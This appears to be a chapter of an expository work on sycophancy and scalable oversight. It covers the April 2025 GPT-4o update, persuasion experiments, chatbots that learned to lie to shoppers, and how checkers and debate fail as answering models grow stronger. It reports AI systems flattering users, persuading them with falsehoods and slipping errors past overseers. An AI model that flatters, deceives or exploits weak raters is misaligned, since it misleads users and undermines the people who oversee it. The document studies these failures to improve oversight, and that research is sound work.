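On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased sycophancy further because it can favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases.

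A small change in the mix of rewards can be enough to reverse what training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a mistaken user scores half a point less than correcting them on the primary reward, but a full point more on thumbs. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the advantage of agreeing is

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5 = 1.5w − 0.5

which is positive once w exceeds a third. At a weight of 30 per cent, training still favours correcting the user, and at 40 per cent it favours agreeing.

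In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the prelaunch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and launched the model.

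The trial with users couldn't have settled the matter, because it mostly measured the same kind of immediate approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. The testers had a more independent standard, since they knew OpenAI's written description of how the model should behave and weren't relying on the model for advice about their own lives.

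By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and block launches over such problems even when user trials look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought training on thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

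### Users who ask about their own beliefs

A user who asks an AI to assess their own business plan wants the plan to be good and probably already believes it is, while a contractor rating the same answer has little reason to care. The user is therefore likely to approve of praise the plan doesn't deserve, and the model can predict this mistake from the question. Contractors also make mistakes, but the question doesn't reveal them.

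Suppose users state a belief and ask whether it is right. They approve an answer that agrees with them with probability a and one that corrects them with probability d, and they have no other way of judging it. If a share u of users are right, then

T − F = (2u − 1)(a − d)

where T and F are the true and false approval rates. With a at 90 per cent, d at 50 per cent and 80 per cent of users right, T is 82 per cent and F is 58 per cent. These users look like helpful raters, but only because they are usually right to begin with.

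Training a model on these users' approval eventually removes any reason to ask it. Suppose the model starts out 90 per cent accurate, whether or not the user is right. Under the exponential weighting used earlier, its accuracy first rises to about 92 per cent, because it stops contradicting users who are right. It then falls towards 80 per cent, the users' own accuracy, as it stops correcting users who are wrong.

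In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's stated views. Shapira and colleagues later tested reward models and found that they scored such answers higher on a minority of prompts. These judgments came from reward models or from raters with no stake in the user's views, so they may understate how much users like being told they are right.

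### Advisers who are always right, half right or always wrong

Users might still protect themselves by learning which advisers to believe. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, and said how confident they were. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its tenth-day size. (The answer is day nine.)

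Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant in half of these conversations, so participants couldn't judge its accuracy from agreement alone. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

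In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second got no feedback. Both experiments ended with a question that the student had been unsure about. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. Its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong on that question. Half of these students saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers on questions that the participants, 263 adults recruited online, had answered confidently. All of them got feedback. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

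| Experiment | Adviser had been right every time | Half the time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, unsure participants | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, unsure participants | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, confident and correct participants | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, confident and correct participants | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: feedback, GPT-5 as adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
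| 4: feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied more on AI advisers that had been right. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the bad adviser's ten-point lead in the third experiment could easily be chance. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment followed an adviser 61 per cent of the time when it had just been wrong four times out of four. Given how unsure they were, they would have done so about 40 per cent of the time by chance. An adviser that always picks the wrong one of two options is useful, because the user can pick the other.

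The experiment in the first row also shows the limits of what students learned from feedback. Across all three groups, students accepted the adviser's answer in the last conversation 76 per cent of the time when it was true and 82 per cent when it was false. The difference was within the range of chance, so a student's acceptance was not a useful sign that the answer was true. Students' accuracy on the last question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

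Feedback on earlier answers teaches people how often an adviser is right, which is different from learning to recognise a wrong answer. In the third experiment, this feedback made participants more likely to accept a falsehood. Those whose adviser had a perfect record accepted its one falsehood 67 per cent of the time if they had learned of that record, and 38 per cent of the time if they hadn't. Those who had learned of it had good reason to trust the adviser, because they had just found out that it had been right on all four questions and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. If a user is right half the time and the adviser 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the adviser is right in four out of five disagreements, so a sensible user of a reliable model will approve most of its mistakes.

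Trust in the AI also began high instead of growing with experience. In people's first conversations in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50 per cent. Being right didn't help the human advisers much afterwards, perhaps because they explained even correct answers badly. When assigned a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.

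These participants had no money at stake and only five short conversations, so people might do better if they had something to lose and months of use. The advisers were also misleading people on purpose, and honest mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### When the truth was more persuasive

Jones and colleagues pooled 677 of these conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded participants more often when it argued for the true answer (81 per cent of the time) than when it argued for the false one (71 per cent).

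Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were already confident. It was about one percentage point at 50 per cent confidence and about 17 at 90 per cent. Over that range, the AI's estimated success at talking people out of their answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent when they were right, but only from 83 to 77 per cent when they were wrong. Confident people who are right presumably know something that a false argument has to contradict.

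The advantage for true answers also depended on conversation. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, among students who got no feedback, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. With one-line hints, the figures were 25 per cent for true answers and 32 per cent for false ones. Part of the advantage in conversation came from the AI giving up, which it did in 8 per cent of conversations where it had to defend a false answer and in one of 1,467 where it defended a true one. When those conversations were excluded, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remained.

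Confidence gives a user seeking advice only limited protection against false answers. People usually ask about things they don't know, and the participants had been at least 90 per cent confident in only 21 per cent of their initial answers. Of those confident answers, 45 per cent were wrong, though the questions were chosen to be hard and people will be better calibrated elsewhere. Confidence also made participants somewhat more resistant to true advice, as well as to false advice.

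Noticing a false claim also did not make people warier of the adviser. Students who got no feedback resisted many of the bad adviser's early false claims but trusted it just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

### What makes an answer persuasive

Political arguments are harder to judge, because events rarely show who was right. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The team measured how much people's agreement with a statement changed on a 100-point scale, then used another model to check about 467,000 factual claims from the conversations. That model's ratings matched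 those of professional fact-checkers well on a sample of the claims.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply lots of facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78 per cent under the others. Some changes in training had a similar effect.

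| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Imitating earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Telling a Llama model to use made-up information | No clear change | −2.5 points |

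The method in the first row is the closest to preference training. At each turn, the team generated at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive, which amounts to selecting for the listener's approval. Accuracy fell only slightly, perhaps because choosing among twelve replies is mild selection.

The last row suggests that falsehood isn't what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors are a by-product of making more claims, since a model that makes 25 claims in a conversation may run out of true ones that support its case. Greater persuasiveness doesn't always come with lower accuracy, as larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate than smaller ones given the same training. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims counted as accurate.

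A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI's lead over the fundraisers was proportionally larger. When asking people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

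Speed and volume explain most of the AI's lead over the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

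Listeners barely noticed false claims, which is the most important result for anyone who wants to use them as raters. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Singhal and colleagues' longer answers may have benefited from the same tendency to treat a large amount of information as a strong case.

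### Rating the advice after acting on it

Feedback can also improve the verdict itself, if the user waits to see the outcome before judging the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* (2025) with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper couldn't. A typical shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution and had to ask the chatbot which of three models had it.

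Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K, but none of the available ones has it. The shopper values a suitable purchase at +1, an unsuitable one at −1 and no purchase at 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one television has 8K and leaves the shopper 90 per cent sure of it, buying that television seems worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. A shopper who rates the answer immediately will therefore rate the lie above the honest answer, and will rate a more convincing lie higher still. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1, which is less than the honest answer's 0.

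Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and letting people suffer real losses would often be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its outcome, and showed the rater that outcome before asking for a verdict. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. If it recognises an unsuitable television 80 per cent of the time, the lie scores 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average, and honesty still scores higher. Liang and colleagues say the important condition is that the chatbot's words can't influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

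The researchers trained small Llama models either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after simulated outcomes. A larger Llama model stood in for human raters. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. With simulated outcomes, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two resulting chatbots and give a rating from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

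| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost identically, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served shoppers better. The improvement also seemed to carry over to other tasks. On a set of tests for invented information, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes. A measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, changed much less, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with simulated outcomes.

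A shop is easy to simulate because whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact. For a question such as whether to leave a job, the simulated outcome is only another model's prediction. Hiding the chatbot's words from the simulator stops them from influencing that prediction, but training can still favour advice that the simulator overrates. If the simulator overestimates how well new freelancers do, the chatbot will learn to recommend freelancing, and the rater will approve after reading about an imaginary success.

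Real outcomes can also give one-sided feedback. In the experiment with people, participants who didn't buy anything received no further information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would never have known. Someone who follows advice to turn down a good job is in the same position, and even a rating they give years later won't reflect the mistake.

### Outcomes that come late, mixed with luck, or never

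Jones and colleagues point out that it may take a long time to learn whether advice on money, diet or careers was right. By then the user may have forgotten what the chatbot said, and the developer may have replaced the model several times. Ratings of the old model could still help train a new one, but the new one may make different mistakes.

Luck also makes it hard to judge advice by its outcome. Suppose a job application written with good advice leads to an interview 30 per cent of the time, and one written with bad advice 20 per cent of the time. An applicant would have to send about 290 applications of each kind to be reasonably sure which advice was better. A developer who hears back from thousands of applicants could find out quickly, and a ten-point difference in approval is enough for training to move in the right direction. This works only if users report what happened and those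 who report aren't mainly the ones who got the interview.

Long-term satisfaction is not a reliable sign of good advice when users never discover the advice's quality. OpenAI's plan to give weight to it makes sense for a recipe or a television, but a driver who paid for unnecessary brake shoes is still satisfied a year later. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that customers of such experts keep worrying even after the repair, because the result doesn't show whether they needed it. A second mechanic could find out by inspecting the old brake shoes before the first one throws them away. Similarly, a specialist could check the facts and reasoning in a chatbot's advice when the model gives it, since waiting won't produce better evidence.

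## What happens to checking as the answering model gets stronger

Chatbots will be more capable next year, but the specialists who check their advice will know about as much as they do now. The chatbots' errors may therefore become harder to catch. Testing this with people is expensive because the same raters would have to judge answers from many models of different strengths. Researchers have mostly used language models as the checkers instead, which lets them vary the answering model, the checker and the question separately.

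### Fifteen models checking one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer questions and to check answers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 reasoning questions, some of them from GPQA Diamond. All had known answers, which the checkers couldn't see.

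Each model answered each question 64 times. The team defined a question's difficulty by the 15 models' average accuracy on it. For each question, the checkers read eight of each model's answers, half of them correct where possible. They wrote out their reasoning and judged each answer correct or incorrect.

Checkers approved more of the correct answers when the questions were easier, but the share of wrong answers they approved showed no clear trend. This seems to be because checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard questions their own solutions are often wrong, so they reject correct answers that don't match. In one group of hard questions, 39 per cent of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own solution.

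The strength of the answering model mainly affected the false approval rate. In maths, the checker Qwen2.5-72B approved 32 per cent of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83 per cent of those from Qwen3-32B, which solves more of the hard problems than the checker does. If the checker approves 95 per cent of correct answers from either model, its approval triples the odds that an answer from the weaker model is correct, but multiplies the odds for the stronger model by only 1.14.

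The two figures come from the same questions, because Zhou and colleagues kept only those that every model had got wrong at least once. Harder questions therefore don't explain why the stronger model's errors were harder to spot. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and with nearly all checkers, including two that reason at length before giving a verdict. It also held when the instructions changed, for instance when the checker was told to solve the problem before judging the answer.

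Mistakes in the benchmarks could explain part of the rise. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a strong model's "error" may be correct, in which case the checker is right to approve it. But this could explain the whole increase from 32 to 83 per cent only if at least half of the official answers were wrong, which is very unlikely.

### Why a stronger model's errors are harder to see

Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that stronger models make fewer surface errors, which a reader can see without solving the problem. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 mini search wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or fact, and missing conclusions. These errors became less common as the answering models got stronger.

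For example, a problem might ask for every number x for which x² = 5x. A weak model may write that x is 4 because 16 equals 20, and any reader will see the mistake. A stronger model may divide both sides by x, get x = 5, and confirm that 25 equals 25. Each line looks fine, but dividing by x discards the other solution, x = 0. To catch the mistake, a checker has to think of a solution that the answer doesn't mention.

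GPT-4.1 mini may have overlooked the subtler contradictions in the stronger models' answers, which would exaggerate the trend, but it is less likely to have overlooked wrong sums or missing conclusions. Comments from the human raters in Wen and colleagues' study suggested a similar change after preference training.

### When a better checker helps

Zhou and colleagues scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers they approved and the share of wrong answers they rejected. Guessing scores 50 per cent. In terms of the two approval rates,

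T − F = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

so a checker with a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent has a gap of 50 points between its true and false approval rates.

Overall, models that solved more problems were better checkers, but the link was weaker on hard questions. On questions that the 15 models got right 40 to 50 per cent of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On questions they got right only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65 per cent in maths and hardly rose at all in the other subjects. Even the best solvers failed many of these questions, so they had no reliable solution to compare with the answer they were checking.

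On the easiest questions, a checker's ability to solve the problem no longer predicted how well it judged answers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these maths problems, yet their balanced accuracy as checkers differed by about ten points. A checker can know how to solve a problem and still miss a subtle fault in a different solution.

Some checkers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions. This can happen when a checker approves only answers that match its own. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. It also approves half of the wrong answers, because a wrong answer matches its choice half the time. Its balanced accuracy is then 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and training a model on its verdicts would make wrong answers more common.

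These results show that replacing a weak checker with a better one may not help a developer much. When the answering model was strong, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors.

### Two senses in which the gap can widen

A rising false approval rate doesn't necessarily make approved answers less reliable, because the stronger model also makes fewer errors. In this invented example, the same rater judges two models.

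| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 90% |
| True approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| False approval rate | 30% | 60% |
| Wrong and approved, as a share of all answers | 12% | 6% |
| Share of approved answers that are correct | 82% | 93% |

The rater is twice as likely to approve any given error from the stronger model, but approves half as many errors in total. Someone who acts on approved answers, such as a doctor using a diagnostic model, should care about the total and would be better off with the stronger model.

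The difference between the approval rates for true and false answers matters to a developer who trains on the verdicts, and it has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 30. By the covariance rule, mild training would improve the stronger model only about a fifth as fast as the weaker one. If people approved more than 90 per cent of false answers, training would make the model worse.

The false approval rate matters by itself when a single error could be disastrous, even if most answers are correct. An engineer who reviews a model's bridge designs has to catch the rare one that would collapse. The rater in the table would catch 70 per cent of the weaker model's faulty designs but only 40 per cent of the stronger model's.

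As models improve, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved can fall or rise. In the table, that share halved because the model's error rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level while the false approval rate doubled. If accuracy had risen only to 70 per cent and the false approval rate had still doubled, the share would have grown from 12 to 18 per cent.

Accuracy also depends on what people ask. Users who find that a model handles easy questions well will probably give it harder ones. If its accuracy then falls back to 60 per cent, and the false approval rate stays at 60 per cent, 24 per cent of all answers will be wrong and approved, twice as many as with the weaker model. Harder questions may also lower the true approval rate, as they did for the model checkers.

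In the experiments, which used the same questions for every model, stronger models were usually still more accurate after checking. Zhou and colleagues compared two Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 181 fairly easy maths problems, before and after discarding the answers that GPT-4o rejected. The larger model's lead in accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.5. GPT-4o had removed more of the smaller model's errors. For the strongest answering models, checking raised accuracy by ten points at most.

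### A model of mismatched players

Knowing the direction of the change wouldn't tell a developer how much worse checking will be with the next model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to calculate it. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable model that is trying to get something past it. Each player has a rating for that game on the Elo scale used in chess, and

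P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. An overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal and about 9 per cent of the time if it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then relate each player's rating in the game to its general ability. At first the rating stays flat, because a player needs some minimum ability to play at all. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Above that minimum, the rating rises in a straight line with general ability, until the player has nothing left to learn about the game and the rating goes flat again. For example, two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses, even if one is much cleverer.

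On this account, a growing difference in general ability makes oversight harder only while it also raises the model's game rating relative to the overseer's. Suppose a human overseer has a rating of 1,000, and the ratings of successive models rise from 800 to an upper plateau of 1,200. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 76 to 24 per cent and then stops falling. When the task is to pass off a wrong factorisation, the model's rating never rises, because the overseer can check the answer by multiplying the factors, and a more able model can't change the result.

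It is hard to find where the plateaus are and how steep the lines are for a real task. Engels and colleagues estimated the curves from games between language models and measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly reflect style. They suggest preference training for future tests, so the curves don't yet provide a forecast for human raters.

Their estimate for debate is barely better than guessing. They considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. From the fitted curves, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the last model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this was the highest rate among the four games studied, and that all the rates fall as the overseen model gets stronger.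 But a debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

### Checkers that do better than their own solutions

Some evidence suggests that checking can keep up with strong models. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to problems from recent mathematics olympiads. Human experts labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, using the official solutions as a guide. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one. Labelling and review took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution.

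When the three models checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

That comparison is a weak test, because a checker that approves every step will match the share of steps written correctly. If six of a solution's ten steps are correct, approving all ten gives six correct verdicts. A checker does better than this if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. The approval rates below are calculated from the summary scores that Pandit and colleagues report for solutions by all three models.

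| Checker | True approval rate for steps | False approval rate for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

A checker with Claude's rates would judge 71 per cent of the steps correctly in a solution where half the steps are correct. It would therefore count as better at checking than at writing, even though it approves more than half of the wrong steps. The weaker of the 29 checkers tested approved almost everything. One fairly good open model accepted a proof of a general claim that Gemini had shown to hold for only one input.

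The study also supports the finding that better models make errors that are harder to spot, though the two research teams overlap. Claude was the weakest solver, and all three checkers found its errors the easiest to catch. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions, so a model's overall strength is only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

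When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer about each solution, its verdicts improved substantially. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 of its quick verdicts barely helped, presumably because the model kept missing the same errors, as a group of hurried human raters might.

### Whether proof checking needs the strongest models

The most encouraging result comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). The study compared six checkers' verdicts on olympiad-level proofs written by language models with human experts' grades. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That gap is modest given how much larger the leading models are. Most of it came from false approvals, which were about 13 percentage points more common among the small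 models. False rejections differed by about one point.

The small models often missed errors they were able to find. Sometimes a checker repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and accepted it. In other cases it found a gap, filled it with its own argument and approved the proof as if that argument had been there. As one remedy, the team told the checker to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

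Naik and colleagues used another AI system to search for instructions like this one. gpt-oss-120B found 137 of 140 known errors with twelve sets of instructions combined, and 108 with the strictest set alone. A checker that looks this hard for faults also rejects many sound proofs, so for giving verdicts the team built a different combination, which collects 12 verdicts, some under general instructions and some under specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, level with or above the leading models.

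This shows that a weaker model can check nearly as well as a stronger one when both read the same proofs. Naik and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the models that wrote the proofs, so their result doesn't contradict the rise in false approvals that Zhou and colleagues found. Clever instructions might slow that rise or only lower the rate at which it starts.

The model that writes the best proofs isn't necessarily the best at grading them. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models sort 1,000 proofs into four grades. The strongest prover, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, earned 65.7 per cent of the available points on a hard set of proof problems, while OpenAI's o3 earned only 20.5 per cent. But o3 gave the same grade as experts 54.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for Gemini. Gemini's grades were slightly closer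 to the experts' on average, so neither model was clearly the better grader.

Checking a fact may differ from checking a proof, because a reader can't work out a date of birth by following an argument. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training.

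### From model checkers to people

Human raters don't improve with each new generation of models, so the most relevant evidence for them is how one fixed checker performs as the answering models get stronger. In that comparison, Qwen2.5-72B's false approval rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent. Newer checkers did better, such as Gemini at 21 per cent, but their results are little help to a developer who relies on people.

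The direction of the change probably carries over to people. They also notice contradictions and wrong sums, so an answer without such surface errors should be harder for anyone to fault. The earlier example of a specialist who is right 74 per cent of the time assumed that their false approval rate stays at 26 per cent however good the model is. That assumption now looks optimistic, at least when the specialist reads the model's reasoning before deciding.

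The size of the change may be quite different when people rather than models do the checking. Language models learn from much of the same text and share many mistakes, so a model checker may be unusually likely to accept another model's errors. A chemist who has learned from laboratory work might catch an error that every model makes. People can also look things up, run an experiment or return to a puzzling step the next day. But they tire, and they skim when short of time, as Wen and colleagues' raters were.

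Some of what helped the small models can also help people. Specific instructions about what to look for helped scientists when Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave them a list of common error patterns. The equivalent of longer reasoning is giving raters more time, which greatly helped Pang and colleagues' readers. But both make checking slower, and models are producing more and more to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how people could keep up, for instance when AI systems automate research and produce code and experiments in bulk.

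Most evidence from human studies on how stronger models affect checking is indirect. Wen and colleagues counted false approvals before and after training, but the training made their models more persuasive without making them more accurate. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is more direct, because training for correct answers made their model better at maths but left its solutions hard for people to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed less often about summaries from a better model, though differences in taste may explain part of this.

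A direct test would have the same people judge several generations of models' answers to the same questions, with the correct answers established independently. Some of the material already exists, because Luong and colleagues had experts grade 840 proofs by 14 models, whose scores on the harder problems ranged from about 3 to 66 per cent. Those grades were the standard of correctness, so we can't tell from them how many errors the graders missed. Other experts could find out whether the graders missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors by spending much longer rechecking a sample of the approved proofs from each model.

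## Critiques and debate as help for the rater

A rater who wouldn't find an error alone may still recognise it when somebody points it out. In the earlier algebra example, a rater could reread the model's solution of x² = 5x several times without noticing the missing root, but would see the mistake in seconds if told to try x = 0. The specialists who checked research reports got this kind of help from an AI agent's objections.

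Language models can write such objections for human raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were harder to criticise. Raters may therefore not keep up with a better answering model, even with help from a better critic.

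### The 2018 proposal and its mixed results

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each model wins by exposing the other's mistakes, so training should favour true answers if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In their experiments, debaters pointed out details that helped a limited judge classify images. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal left open whether people would be good enough judges.

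Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In the first tests on reading questions, Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short debates. When Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the story from the judge but not from the debaters, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

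In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The gains were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments therefore probably came from the debaters telling the judge what the story said. That is useful to a rater who has no time to read, but it doesn't show that debate helps someone judge reasoning they can already see.

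The comparison could also overstate the advantage of debate, because researchers often had the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half of cases. A judge who believed every consultant would then be right 50 per cent of the time, even if the consultant would have picked the right answer 90 per cent of the time if allowed to choose.

### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids that problem by letting the models choose their positions. One copy of a strong model answers a question and argues for its answer. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Tests or a known solution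 determined which answers were right.

The team scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets zero on the second score, however many of the answers are correct. The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. Its last two columns come from a simpler comparison, where the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening statement.

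| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Change in true approval rate | Change in false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
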